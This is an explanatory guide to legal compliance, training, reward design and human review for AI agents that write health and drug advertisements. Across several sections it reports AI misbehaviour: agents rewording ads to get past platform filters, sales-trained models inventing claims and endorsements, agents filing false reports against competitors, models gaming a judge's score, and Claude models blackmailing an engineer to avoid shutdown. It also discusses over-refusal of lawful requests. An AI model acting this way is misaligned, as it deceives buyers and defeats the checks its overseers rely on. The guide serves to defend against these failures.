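Most countries prohibit companies from advertising prescription drugs to the public. The United States and New Zealand are the usual exceptions. ConductAtlas, a site that analyzes companies' policies, notes that the European Union's ban comes from Directive 2001/83/EC. The United Kingdom's medicines regulator, the MHRA, enforces a similar ban. Over-the-counter medicines are generally easier to advertise, but local conditions apply. In the United Kingdom, for example, Amazon doesn't allow "buy one get one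 free" offers on painkillers such as ibuprofen.

In the United States, where the FDA has approved the Wegovy pill for weight loss, its maker could lawfully run the line "Ask your doctor whether the Wegovy pill could help you lose weight" if the advertisement included the required risk information. In the United Kingdom the same advertisement would be unlawful, however much risk information it included, because it promotes a prescription drug to the public.

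Google's *Update to Healthcare and Medicines Policy (July 2025)* (2025) lets certified telehealth companies advertise in the United Kingdom, but they may not promote prescription drugs in the ad or on the landing page. A British telehealth company could instead write "Talk to a clinician online about managing your weight". A company that sent British and American visitors to the same page about Wegovy would break the rule.

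Some countries that permit drug advertising restrict it more than the United States does. In New Zealand, Amazon requires consumer ads for medicines to include the advertiser's name and address, and prohibits patient testimonials and endorsements by health professionals. Google and Meta both list Canada among the countries where companies may promote prescription drugs, but Amazon limits Canadian ads to the drug's name, price and quantity, so the line about losing weight wouldn't be allowed there. Google permits these ads only "in accordance with local laws", so an agent that checked only whether Canada was on Google's list would miss the restriction.

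### The check in order

The agent should begin with the country, because no platform certificate can make an unlawful advertisement lawful.

1. **Find out who will see the ad.** The agent lists the platforms and the countries where the audience lives. The seller's own address doesn't settle this.
2. **Check the law in each country.** If a country bars public advertising of the product, the agent removes that country from the campaign.
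3. **Check the advertiser.** It confirms that the platform accepts this kind of business and that any certificate is current and covers the right website and country.
4. **Check the words and pictures.** It reads every policy that applies. For a weight-loss drug, that includes the platform's rules on body image as well as those on medicines.
5. **Check the targeting.** It sets the minimum age and removes any keywords or audiences that the platform doesn't allow.
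6. **Open the destination.** It views the page as a visitor from the target country would, including any pop-ups and links to a shop.
7. **Check what the platform may change.** It previews or turns off automatic edits and adds any AI label the law requires.
8. **Save the rules with their dates.** It repeats the check before each campaign and whenever a policy changes. OpenAI revised its advertising policies seven times between April and November 2026.

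If the agent can't answer one of these questions, it should hold the ad back from that platform or country. It can still run the versions that have passed the checks for other platforms or countries.

### Rewording to get past a filter

Suppose TikTok rejects Larkfield's advertisement because it promotes a weight-loss injection. Larkfield then asks the agent to replace "semaglutide injection" with "s3maglutide" or "the skinny shot". The agent should refuse, because Larkfield wants wording that customers will still recognize as a weight-loss injection but that TikTok's filter may miss.

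A compliant rewrite changes what buyers believe, not just what the software detects. To check for evasion, the agent can ask whether the platform would still reject the ad if a reviewer understood it as buyers do. If Larkfield's ad and landing page both offered consultations without mentioning or picturing an injection, that would be a different offer, which TikTok could judge separately. Showing reviewers a harmless page and sending buyers to another one is also evasion. OpenAI prohibits advertisers from hiding violations from reviewers or trying to get around its policies.

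A seller accepts a platform's rules in order to advertise there, even though those rules aren't laws and some of them block truthful information, such as the calcium claim that Amazon bars. The seller can still make that claim on its own website or on a platform that allows it. Evading the platform's rules wouldn't help with the law either. The FDA and the FTC judge the message that people receive, and a deliberate misspelling could suggest that the seller knew the ad was a problem.

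An agent can also learn to evade filters without anyone asking. Imagine that it automatically rewrites and resubmits each rejected ad, and that the platform catches 90% of the versions that carry a barred message. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 versions gets through is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88, or 88%

Real results wouldn't be independent because similar versions tend to fail together, but an agent that learned from each rejection might succeed even more often. The operator should therefore make the agent stop after a policy rejection, identify the rule, and either change the message or send the case to a person.

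In ads for protective equipment such as face masks, Amazon bans "FDA Approved" but not "FDA certified", provided the seller can substantiate it. Many buyers would take the two phrases to mean the same thing, so an agent that replaced the first with the second would avoid the banned phrase but could still mislead them.

Filters also reject some lawful ads, and even then the agent should not misspell words to get past them. If a filter blocks the federal supplement disclaimer, the agent should appeal, attach the regulation that sets the disclaimer's wording, and hold the ad until the platform replies.

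## Training an agent that is also rewarded for sales

An agent that resubmits rejected ads until one gets through is learning from feedback, but the feedback sellers care most about is sales. A company can use sales feedback by showing the agent last week's best-selling headlines or by fine-tuning the underlying model (training it further on selected examples). Either way, the agent may learn that a false claim sells better than a true one.

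### What models learn from buyers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to write more persuasive sales pitches and checked whether the pitches became less truthful. Each was told to read Amazon's description of an electronics product and write pitches that stayed true to it. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 customers with different biographies. Each customer compared two pitches, commented on them and chose one.

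The researchers tried two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred and discarded the other. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments, which could teach it why a pitch had worked.

To measure misrepresentation, the researchers asked GPT-4o whether each pitch involved conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive, using wording based on the FTC Act. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 pitches. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case made of "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description didn't mention silicone.

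| Model and training method | Contests won against the untrained model | Pitches flagged before training | Pitches flagged after training | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 5.7% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | 57.1% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | 39.6% |

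El and Zou's headline result is that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. The "increase in sales" is how far the trained model's win rate in the contests exceeded 50%, in percentage points.

The 14.0% increase is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it amounts to about three more flagged pitches per 1,000. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of the checks it flagged pitches from the trained and untrained models at exactly the same rate, so the whole difference comes from the other check.

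A second experiment provides better evidence. In it, the researchers described customers by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography. The share of Llama's pitches that were flagged rose from 2.44% to 3.58% after text feedback, and it was higher in every check. Misrepresentation increased in all eight combinations of model, training method and customer type, although several increases were small compared with the variation between checks.

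Qwen's results in the table are odd because misrepresentation rose by about half while sales hardly moved. A company that trained this model would have taken on more legal risk with almost no gain in sales.

Simulated customers may not behave like real ones. El and Zou partly tested this by showing pairs of descriptions to 38 people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. But those people didn't spend money or return disappointing products. El and Zou suggest that real users could punish fabrications because they have outside knowledge. That seems likely for a watch case, which a buyer can touch, but less likely for a capsule that supposedly lowers blood pressure, so the lack of returns in the test may matter less for health products than for electronics.

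The researchers also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI's system rejected the election-material job as unsafe but accepted the sales job.

### Rules, competitors and unrelated training data

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) had marketing agents compete under nine advertising rules adapted from Meta's policies. Between 16 and 64 agents each promoted one product on a simulated social network, seeking the votes of 64 simulated users over 15 rounds. Among other things, the rules prohibited deceptive claims, posts implying that the advertiser knew about a viewer's health, and posts that shamed people about their bodies. Posts promoting drugs had to follow the restrictions for that category.

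In one version of the experiment, half of the agents ran on a model that the researchers had fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code, and the other half ran on the same base model fine-tuned on good advice and secure code. Neither set of examples involved marketing, and every agent received the rules. The agents trained on bad examples still broke the rules substantially more often, for instance by inventing product claims and user endorsements. Some agents also filed false reports against competitors to get them removed.

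GPT-5-mini, which judged violations, tended to miss some that a more expensive judge caught, so the reported rates are probably too low. The simulation is also simple, and the researchers knowingly chose bad training data. A company wouldn't do that on purpose, but a supplement seller might fine-tune an agent on ten years of its own advertising, including claims that its lawyers later withdrew. The agent could learn more than a few forbidden phrases from those claims, so the seller should remove them before training.

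Dividing the work among several agents may make things worse. The 2026 study *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* included a scenario about marketing a painkiller for overly broad uses.

Not every experiment finds that commercial training increases deception. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a model whose incentives conflicted with honesty had a deception rate of 51% before further training. Training it toward the business's goals raised the rate by at most eight percentage points, an increase that could have been due to chance. Fine-tuning it toward honesty lowered the rate to 40%.

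In the same study, after the researchers trained the model on conversations graded for deception, its lies succeeded more than 75% of the time, up from 41%. This happened whether they were trying to reward honesty or business results. The model may have learned from the graded examples what makes a lie convincing.

### What a false claim earns

Suppose a supplement advertisement produces 20 sales for every 1,000 views, and a version with a false claim produces 26. If the seller makes $30 on each sale, the false version earns an extra 6 × $30 = $180. If someone catches the claim 10% of the time, the penalty deters the seller only when:

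0.10 × penalty > $180, so penalty > $1,800

This assumes the seller keeps the $180 even when caught. If the seller also has to give it back, the penalty must exceed $1,620.

The penalty needed to deter the false claim grows with the size of the campaign. At a million views, the false claim earns $180,000 more, so with a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $1.8 million. NextMed, the telehealth company with the fake testimonials, has to pay $150,000. With the same chance of being caught, a payment of that size would deter this false claim only in campaigns of up to about 83,000 views.

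Buyers also lose more than the $180. All 26 saw the false claim, and even the 20 who might have bought the product anyway may now expect it to replace their medicine.

An agent can have a stronger incentive to make false claims than its owner does. A fine might arrive two years after the campaign, but an agent that learns from each night's sales receives its reward the next morning. Unless the operator builds a penalty into that reward, the agent is rewarded for the six extra sales and never penalized for the false claim. An internal check can catch far more false claims than a regulator does. If it caught 90% of them, a penalty above $200 would be enough to outweigh the gain from the extra sales.

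*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) tested changing the incentives in simulated markets by adding warranties to a reputation system. The warranties nearly eliminated deception by sellers under pressure from platform fees or financial distress, but made little difference during a price war. They would also be hard to apply to many health claims, because a buyer who can't tell whether a capsule worked won't know to ask for a refund.

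### Requests based on a false premise

Sellers often ask for something untrue without realizing it, and a model trained to be helpful may write it. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested models with requests such as "Tell me why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol". Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen, so the comparison makes no sense. Earlier tests showed that the models could match brand names to generic names almost perfectly. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still complied with all 50 such requests, while Llama 3 70B, which refused most often, refused 21.

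Better prompts made the models refuse much more often. GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused more than 60% of the requests when told they could refuse. When the prompt also included a hint to recall the facts about the drugs first, each model refused 47 of 50 requests and gave the correct reason.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and the smaller Llama 3 8B on 300 illogical drug requests paired with clear refusals. They tested both models on 100 requests about cancer drugs that weren't in the training data. GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100, and Llama's rose from 30 to 99. Both models also improved on false premises about singers, writers and places, so they had learned something more general than a list of drug names.

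All of these models are old, and newer ones do better on related tests. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.2 million trials on five more recent models. When a user included a false medical claim in the first message, the models endorsed it 2.5% of the time. When a model had already answered correctly and the user then objected, it gave in 7.0% of the time. The rate after an objection ranged from 0.4% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.1% for a model derived from DeepSeek-R1. GPT-OSS-120B was also the judge for the whole experiment, so its own score may be less reliable.

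A marketing agent should expect the seller to object when it proposes a rewrite, and the seller may also claim authority. In the experiment, a model's odds of abandoning a correct answer were 2.6 times as high when the objector claimed to be a physician as when the objector was a layperson. Supplying the verified answer in the model's instructions reduced the rate of abandoning correct answers after an objection only from 7.8% to 6.3%.

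Using a more capable model may not fully solve this problem. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) cites research showing that larger models resist false beliefs better, but that models that reason before answering may rationalize them. A developer should therefore train the agent on both single requests and whole conversations in which the seller complains, claims to be a doctor and asks again.

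### Written rules and paired examples

A developer can write the rules into the agent's instructions, but El and Zou's models became less truthful despite an instruction to stick to the product description. The alternative is to train the model to apply the rules. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains how OpenAI did this for GPT-5 with a method called safe-completion training.

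A model first answers requests that include the relevant written policy and an instruction to consult it. A judge model discards the unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on the remaining answers and the reasoning behind them, but leaves the policy out of the requests so that the model learns to work through the rules from memory. The training examples contain full answers, partial answers that stay within the rules, and refusals that give a reason and suggest an alternative. A marketing agent also needs examples of responses that ask for missing facts.

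The most useful training examples for health claims would be pairs with the same wording but different facts. Without such pairs, the model may learn to avoid certain words without learning what makes a claim unlawful.

| Requested claim | Facts the agent has | Response to train |
|---|---|---|
| "Relieves headache pain" | Ibuprofen, with this use on the label | Write it |
| "Relieves headache pain" | A herbal supplement | Drop the claim and write about the ingredients |
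| "Helps adults who lift weights gain more leg strength" | Creatine, with two suitable trials | Write it |
| "Helps adults who lift weights gain more leg strength" | Creatine, with only a supplier's brochure | Ask for a trial, and draft without the claim |

The training set also needs pairs of examples that express the same unlawful claim in different words. The agent should respond the same way to "reverses diabetes" and "say goodbye to your glucose meter."

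Tencent, the Chinese technology company, has trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on pairs of rejected and rewritten ads. To create the pairs, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *R^3*, first asked Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite the text of rejected video ads. When a rewrite failed the platform's automated check, the system kept trying until one passed, then compared the last failure with the first success and recorded a lesson from the difference. One lesson was to delete a word like "ultimate" instead of looking for a synonym. After training Qwen3-8B on the pairs, the researchers improved it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from the scores they receive.

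The finished model produced text that passed the check for 85.5% of test ads, compared with 77.1% for Gemini 3 Flash without the recorded lessons. In a three-day trial on a live platform, advertisers adopted its rewrites 21% more often than those of a version without the reinforcement learning. The finished model did worst on misleading exaggeration, where 76.2% passed. That category is also the closest to health claims, since the paper's example is a claim that a cream makes people "look 20 years younger instantly".

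### Designing the reward

If the reward depends only on avoiding violations, the agent learns to cut too much. When Chen, Hu and colleagues rewarded only compliance, their model reached a pass rate of 89.9% but changed an average of 11.3 sentences per ad, up from 7.7 before reinforcement learning. They fixed this by adding rewards for light editing and coherent text that counted only if the ad passed the compliance check.

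OpenAI's safe-completion reward multiplies two scores, each between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A seriously unsafe answer gets a safety score of 0 and therefore no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but scores low on helpfulness. A refusal that includes an explanation and a good alternative can score well on both, so training encourages the model to respond that way.

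OpenAI compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two otherwise similar models, using about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts on subjects such as crime, hate speech and private data. Safe-completion training produced safer answers when a request could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe answers when the purpose was clear. The safe answers it produced were also more helpful. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for health advertising.

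The method suits advertising because it judges the output rather than the user's apparent intentions, and a false headline is just as misleading when the seller asks for it politely. OpenAI's older model o3, which was trained to refuse harmful requests, gave full instructions for igniting a firework material when the question sounded technical but refused when asked bluntly for the same information.

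If an operator replaced "helpfulness" with sales in the reward, the agent could get a higher reward for a false advertisement than for an honest one. In the earlier example, the honest version makes 20 sales and the false one makes 26. If the judge rates the false version as only slightly misleading, with a safety score of 0.8, its reward is 26 × 0.8 = 20.8. The honest version gets 20 × 1 = 20, so the agent learns to write the false one. Any safety score above 20/26, or about 0.77, has this effect.

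The operator should therefore give no reward at all to an advertisement with a health claim that fails the check, and let sales decide only among those that pass. This also makes an imperfect check more effective. An agent that loses its entire reward when caught, rather than only the extra $180, does worse by lying as long as the check catches more than about 23% of false versions:

6 ÷ 26 ≈ 0.23

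That calculation assumes every false version is equally likely to be caught. An agent that learns from thousands of attempts will look for wording that the judge never catches, where the deterrent is zero.

The agent should still refuse some requests, such as one to advertise the semaglutide capsule as a supplement. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to have a model keep refusing but also explain the problem and suggest something constructive.

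### Training on reasons

A developer can also teach the model why an answer is right. A model that sees only the answer might learn that "reverse" is a forbidden word. The developer can explain that someone with diabetes could believe the headline and stop taking insulin. That reason applies equally to a picture or a testimonial.

Anthropic has tested this idea on a different problem. Its older Claude models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehavior on one such test to about zero. Training it directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits.

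Clauday's summary of the work, *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, reports that training on good responses cut the rate of blackmail in a test from 22% to 15%. When the same responses included the ethical reasoning behind them, the rate fell to 3%.

It's uncertain how much of this would carry over to a marketing agent. Blackmail is plainly wrong, but an agent needs to know FDA rules to recognize that "supports healthy blood sugar" can be acceptable in one context and not in another. The training might also change the agent's behavior only in situations that resemble the examples. For example, an agent that learned honesty from conversations about supplements might not apply it when filling in an advertising account's keyword fields.

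Later sales training could also undo what the agent learned about health claims. In another 2026 project, in which AI agents developed fixes for alignment failures, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not tested whether the improvements lasted through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. An operator that retrains its agent on sales every month would be doing this kind of further training, so it should mix health-claim examples into each round and test the agent again before using the new version.

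Explanations are probably worth including anyway, since they take little extra work once someone has written the examples. A company reviewer may also use them to answer a seller who asks why a claim disappeared.

### Refusals, disclaimers and evasive wording

Training a model to reject false claims can also make it refuse valid requests. After Chen, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned two models to reject illogical requests, GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 of 20 valid requests and Llama 3 8B with only 12. The researchers considered this a reasonable balance because the models explained their refusals, but an explanation would probably not satisfy a seller whose lawful ibuprofen advertisement was refused. Twenty requests are too few to give a precise rate, but the likely cause is that all 300 training examples ended in refusal. A better training set would include plenty of lawful requests, especially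 ones that mention diseases, drugs and symptoms.

If the judge treats disclaimers as a sign of caution, the agent can learn to add "consult your doctor" to everything, because the phrase raises the score and doesn't reduce sales much. Chen, Ren and colleagues avoided this mistake in the experiment on search agents described earlier. Their judge counted a health recommendation as an endorsement even when the agent told the user to discuss it with a doctor first. A judge of advertisements should also ignore a disclaimer unless the law requires it or it corrects something buyers would otherwise misunderstand.

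Evasive wording is the hardest of these problems, because an agent that has learned to use it looks compliant. Chen, Hu and colleagues noticed what they call "pseudo-compliance", such as changing "No. 1" to "First Choice", and told their system to look for it. But they also gave an edit full marks for preserving the advertiser's message if it only replaced prohibited terms with compliant synonyms. That may be acceptable for a boast about an education app, but "reverses diabetes" is unlawful because of its message, so a synonym that preserves that message should score zero.

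Tencent's compliance score came from the platform's detection model, so a high score means that the ad passed the detector, not that its claims were true. A health advertiser needs a judge that is given the product's label and the trial, writes down what a buyer would believe after seeing the ad, and compares that with the evidence. The advertiser should also keep a different judge, or human reviewers, entirely out of the training, because an agent can't learn to satisfy a judge whose scores it never receives.

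### Fixed training or current rules

A model's training can't cover legal changes made after it ends. A model trained before November 2026, for example, would not have been trained on the new eye warning for GLP-1 drugs. Tencent's researchers acknowledge the same weakness in their system, which may need new training examples and further training when the platform's rules change.

The alternative is retrieval, in which the agent looks up the current rule before it writes. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) measured how much difference this could make by asking 28 models 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which vaccines the government funds and what doctors may bill for. Each model was asked each question once without the text of the rule and once with it.

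Without the rule, the models' accuracy ranged from 51.5% to 92.7%. Supplying the rule corrected 86% of their wrong answers. One question was about a recently changed vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults. All 28 models got it wrong without the rule, 25 of them by giving the earlier Australian rule, and all 28 got it right when given the current one.

Epstein could trace the origin of 153 wrong answers from the first ten models. Two-thirds gave an Australian rule that was no longer in force, and 22% gave another country's rule. An American model writing for a Canadian audience could easily give American rules by mistake.

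Epstein supplied the right passage each time, which a real retrieval system won't always do. In a separate test, the first ten models searched the web themselves and scored between 84% and 95%. But a marketing agent searching the open web could also find supplement sellers' own descriptions of the law, so it should instead search a library of dated, official documents that the operator maintains.

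Even an expert's library can be out of date. Epstein first took the answer to a question about rheumatic fever from a 2017 review, but the Australian guideline had changed in 2020. Until he found the mistake, he marked 19 of the 28 models wrong for giving the current treatment period. Each document in an operator's library should therefore have a date by which someone must recheck it.

Retrieving a rule also doesn't guarantee that the model will apply it properly. One of Epstein's questions depended on a passage containing the words "unless there are exceptional circumstances". Thirteen of the 28 models had the passage and still answered that no exception applied. The FDA's exceptions are at least as easy to miss. One of them lets supplement sellers compare a product with a drug that isn't for a disease.

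Retrieval also doesn't remove the incentive to sell. El and Zou's models had the true product description when they misrepresented the product. An agent could retrieve the FDA's ten criteria for disease claims and use them to find the mildest phrase that still makes buyers think of diabetes. The agent still has to be trained to follow the rule, even if it can retrieve the current text.

| What the agent needs | Where it should come from | Reason |
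|---|---|---|
| Judging an advertisement by what buyers would believe | Training | It applies to every product and rarely changes |
| Refusing to invent customers, doctors or studies | Training | The seller may press for them after the agent has declined |
| Asking for the label and the full trial report | Training | The agent must know what is missing before it can look anything up |
| The exact wording and placement of a disclaimer | Retrieval | It depends on the product and the page, and the rules may change |
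| A drug's approved uses and risks | Retrieval | Labels change, sometimes during a campaign |
| Platform and country rules | Retrieval | They differ from place to place and change often |

Training should include practice with retrieved documents. In some examples, the library could contain a rule that contradicts one the model learned earlier, so that the model learns to follow the newer document. In others, the document could be missing or past its review date, and the correct response would be to leave out the claim and tell the operator which document needs replacing.

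## Reviewing advertisements and auditing the agent

Even a carefully trained agent will sometimes write an unlawful advertisement. A reviewer can stop the advertisement before the public sees it. An audit measures how often the agent makes such mistakes, which the operator needs to know before letting it publish anything without review.

### Review before publication

Drug companies usually put promotional material through medical, legal and regulatory review. A medical reviewer compares the claims with the studies, a regulatory specialist compares them with the drug's label and the FDA's rules, and a lawyer looks for other risks, such as an unfair comparison with a competitor. The writer revises the piece until all three approve it.

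Companies can't rely on the FDA to catch mistakes before the public sees them. For most products, the agency receives promotional material at about the same time as the public does, according to *The United States Food and Drug Administration and Prescription Drug Promotion*. Companies may ask the agency for advice beforehand, and many do when they launch a drug or plan a television advertisement.

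*Benchmarking Medical Information Services Beyond the Unsolicited Requests* reports a survey of the departments that handle medical questions at drug companies. About half helped review promotional material, and most of those checked the accuracy of the claims. Only 6 of 15 companies checked whether patients would understand the material meant for them, and 11 of 15 had no benchmark for how many reviewers they needed. Without a benchmark, a company could double its output with an AI agent and not notice that its reviewers were falling behind.

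A small supplement seller rarely has three reviewers. It could pay an outside specialist to approve a set of claims, then have an employee check that each advertisement uses those claims as approved.

Reviewers work faster if the agent hands over more than the copy. For the creatine advertisement from earlier, the file might contain the following.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Finished advertisement | The headline, picture, audience and product page, as buyers will see them |
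| Claims | Express: 5 g a day helps healthy adults who lift weights gain more leg strength. Implied: the difference is big enough to matter. |
| Sources | The page in each trial report that compares creatine with placebo |
| Changes | "Anyone" became "healthy adults who lift weights", and "guaranteed" is gone. |
| Doubts | The man in the picture is very muscular, but the trials measured strength, not muscle size. |

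An agent is most likely to leave out its doubts about a claim, especially if its training rewarded it for getting drafts approved. If a field for doubts is compulsory, the agent could just fill it with "individual results may vary". The operator should instead require the agent to name the doubtful claim and the fact that would settle it.

A qualified person should approve:

- every new health claim, and every new wording of an approved one
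- anything that promotes a prescription or compounded drug
- testimonials, expert endorsements and before-and-after pictures
- pictures that a viewer could connect with a disease
- any audience that the agent selects by health interest
- the first use of an approved claim in a new country

The agent can change a price or a background color without asking, as long as the new price is correct and the disclosures stay readable. Each approval should cover one exact version. If the agent shortens the headline to fit a smaller space, the approval no longer applies. Software can enforce this by comparing the file about to be published with the one the reviewer approved.

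### Making human approval effective

People miss many problems when most of what they review is acceptable. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (Liu, Haque and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Amazon that writes search advertisements. Human reviewers read 150,000 of them and rejected 2.79%. The researchers checked a sample of these decisions and judged 3% of the acceptances and 29% of the rejections to be mistakes.

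Three percent sounds low, but the reviewers accepted so many advertisements that the wrong acceptances probably outnumbered the correct rejections:

wrongly accepted: 0.03 × 97.21% ≈ 2.9% of all advertisements

rightly rejected: 0.71 × 2.79% ≈ 2.0% of all advertisements

By this estimate, the reviewers caught only about 40% of the advertisements they should have rejected. The estimate is rough because it depends on a rounded figure from a sample. Also, the most common reason for rejection, in nearly half of cases, was irrelevance, which isn't a legal problem. But someone reviewing supplement advertisements has the same difficulty staying alert after fifty acceptable drafts.

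The operator can measure a reviewer's attention by planting advertisements with known defects among the real drafts. The operator must block the planted advertisements from publication even if the reviewer approves them. The share of defects the reviewer catches affects how much freedom the agent should have. In the earlier calculation, the agent could submit a draft with up to a 4.8% chance of being unlawful, because the reviewer caught 80% of unlawful claims. If the reviewer catches only 40%, the limit falls to about 1.7%.

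It also helps to show the reviewer the relevant page of the trial beside the claim, and to hide the agent's verdict until the reviewer has reached their own. The reviewer shouldn't earn a bonus tied to the campaign's sales. If the queue grows too long, the operator should slow the agent down rather than ask reviewers to read faster.

### Tests of automated review

Liu and colleagues estimate that their automated review was 200 times cheaper than human review and 42 times faster. The system first removed advertisements that broke simple rules, such as a ban on the word "sale". A model then scored the rest on whether they were relevant to the search and neither too narrow nor too vague.

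The system agreed with the human reviewers on 89.57% of advertisements, which is less impressive than it sounds. A system that approved everything would have agreed with them 97.21% of the time. The automated reviewer approved 1.53% of all advertisements against the humans' judgment, so it missed about 55% of those they rejected:

1.53 ÷ 2.79 ≈ 0.55

It rejected another 8.90% that the humans had accepted. With the strictest settings, it missed about 35% of the humans' rejections but wrongly rejected more than a third of all the advertisements.

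About one in seven rejections by human reviewers was for overclaiming. At least one advertisement in the project was for a supplement, Athletic Greens, and mentioned vitamins and minerals "for energy and health". But Liu and colleagues give no separate score for health claims, and their reviewers didn't check advertisements against clinical trials.

Capital One, the American bank, has tested a system that checks marketing emails against 460 requirements (Purpura, Chen and Shinde, 2026, *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content*). A search model first picks the 50 requirements most relevant to a draft. A reasoning model then compares the draft with each one, decides whether there is a violation and explains its decision.

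The search step found 89% of the relevant requirements. The best reasoning model caught 74% of violations, and 64% of the violations it reported were real. If the two steps fail independently, the whole system would catch about two-thirds of violations:

0.89 × 0.74 ≈ 0.66

Another version caught 92% of violations, but only because it flagged about 92% of all drafts, including lawful ones. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 92% detection rate, but that figure is useless without the share of lawful drafts that were also flagged.

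Purpura and colleagues trained a reasoning model that reached 66.5% accuracy when they rewarded explanations resembling a reference explanation, compared with 54.7% when they rewarded correct answers. But the models were small, and another AI model wrote and labeled the test cases, which concerned bank products rather than health claims. The researchers recommend using the system only with human supervision.

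An automated reviewer's explanation can be persuasive even when it is wrong. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing*, Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,143 Instagram posts by Dutch influencers and asked whether each was an advertisement, and why. The best model's F1 score, which penalizes both missed advertisements and false alarms, was 0.93 out of 1. On 95 posts that had divided or puzzled the human experts, the best score was about 0.80.

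Two legally trained assistants then examined the explanations for 60 of the posts. When the models received only the names of the Dutch advertising codes, about 80% of their explanations cited no specific rule. When they received the text of the codes, that share fell below 6%, and the assistants found the explanations more helpful. But the extra text didn't consistently improve the models' decisions. A senior legal scholar who read four of the explanations compared them to the work of a weak first-year law student.

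The assistants often disagreed about errors, so the exact rates are uncertain. The study also didn't assess whether any health claim was true. Still, Gui and colleagues give a good reason for a reviewer to read the cited rule rather than trust a fluent summary of it.

Pictures need a different kind of check. In *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment*, Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026) broke the UK's advertising code into small yes-or-no questions about an image, such as whether a cartoon character appeals strongly to children. A model answered the questions, and a program combined the answers according to the rule's logic. On advertising images, this method had an F1 score of 74.9 out of 100, compared with 57.1 when the same model judged the image against the whole rule. The test included advertisements for medicines, nutrition and slimming, but the score covers all subjects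 together.

An operator could break the FDA's criteria for disease claims into specific questions. "Does the picture show a glucose meter?" is easier to answer reliably than "Does this advertisement make a disease claim?" When a rule changes, the operator can rewrite a question instead of retraining the model. But a picture can suggest diabetes in a way that none of the questions covers, so someone still has to judge the whole advertisement.

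In *Using artificial intelligence (AI) to assess the prevalence of false or misleading…* (2024), Rose, Bewley and colleagues used GPT-4 to check the websites of British practitioners of therapies such as reflexology and reiki for false or misleading health claims. GPT-4 flagged such claims on 704 of 725 sites.

Four of the researchers checked the AI's work on 23 relevant pages. Each first looked for misleading claims independently, then they agreed on which ones the UK's advertising regulator would probably object to. The AI found 36 of these, while the researchers found 39.5 on average. It wrongly flagged two claims, compared with an average of 4.8 for the researchers.

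GPT-4 therefore did about as well as a human expert on this sample, and newer models may do better. But the researchers chose therapies they consider pseudoscientific, so the pages contained many bad claims, and the test provides little evidence of how often GPT-4 would raise false alarms on a mostly lawful site. Claims for reiki are also easier to judge than "Fall asleep 20 minutes faster", which looks reasonable unless the reviewer checks it against the trial.

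*How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?* (2025) has the opposite limitation. The researchers tested models on food and nutrient claims from British and EU registers but included only claims that regulators had authorized, so a model that approved every claim would have scored 100%.

Nobody appears to have published a test on American health advertisements that includes lawful and unlawful examples along with the evidence for each. Until someone does, an operator should use automated review to decide which advertisements human reviewers read first, not to replace them.

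### Who is responsible for the agent's mistakes

An advertiser probably can't escape responsibility by blaming its agent. That excuse didn't help Purolea, whose owner said her AI agent had never told her about a required manufacturing check. In its April 2026 warning letter, the FDA said that if Purolea resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorized person in the company's quality unit must review and clear the output.

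The FDA based this demand on manufacturing regulations, which don't govern advertising. Its objections to the disease claims on Purolea's labels didn't mention AI. The letter was the agency's fourth to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). In Eglovitch (2026), *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, an attorney cautions that the letter doesn't mean the FDA opposes AI. The same excuse probably wouldn't help an advertiser either, since the FTC doesn't have to prove intent to deceive.

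The agent's maker is in a less certain position. In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, of giving customers the means to deceive people with fake reviews. It also alleged that offering the tool was an unfair practice. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Rytr settled, and the final order that December banned it from selling any service for writing reviews or testimonials.

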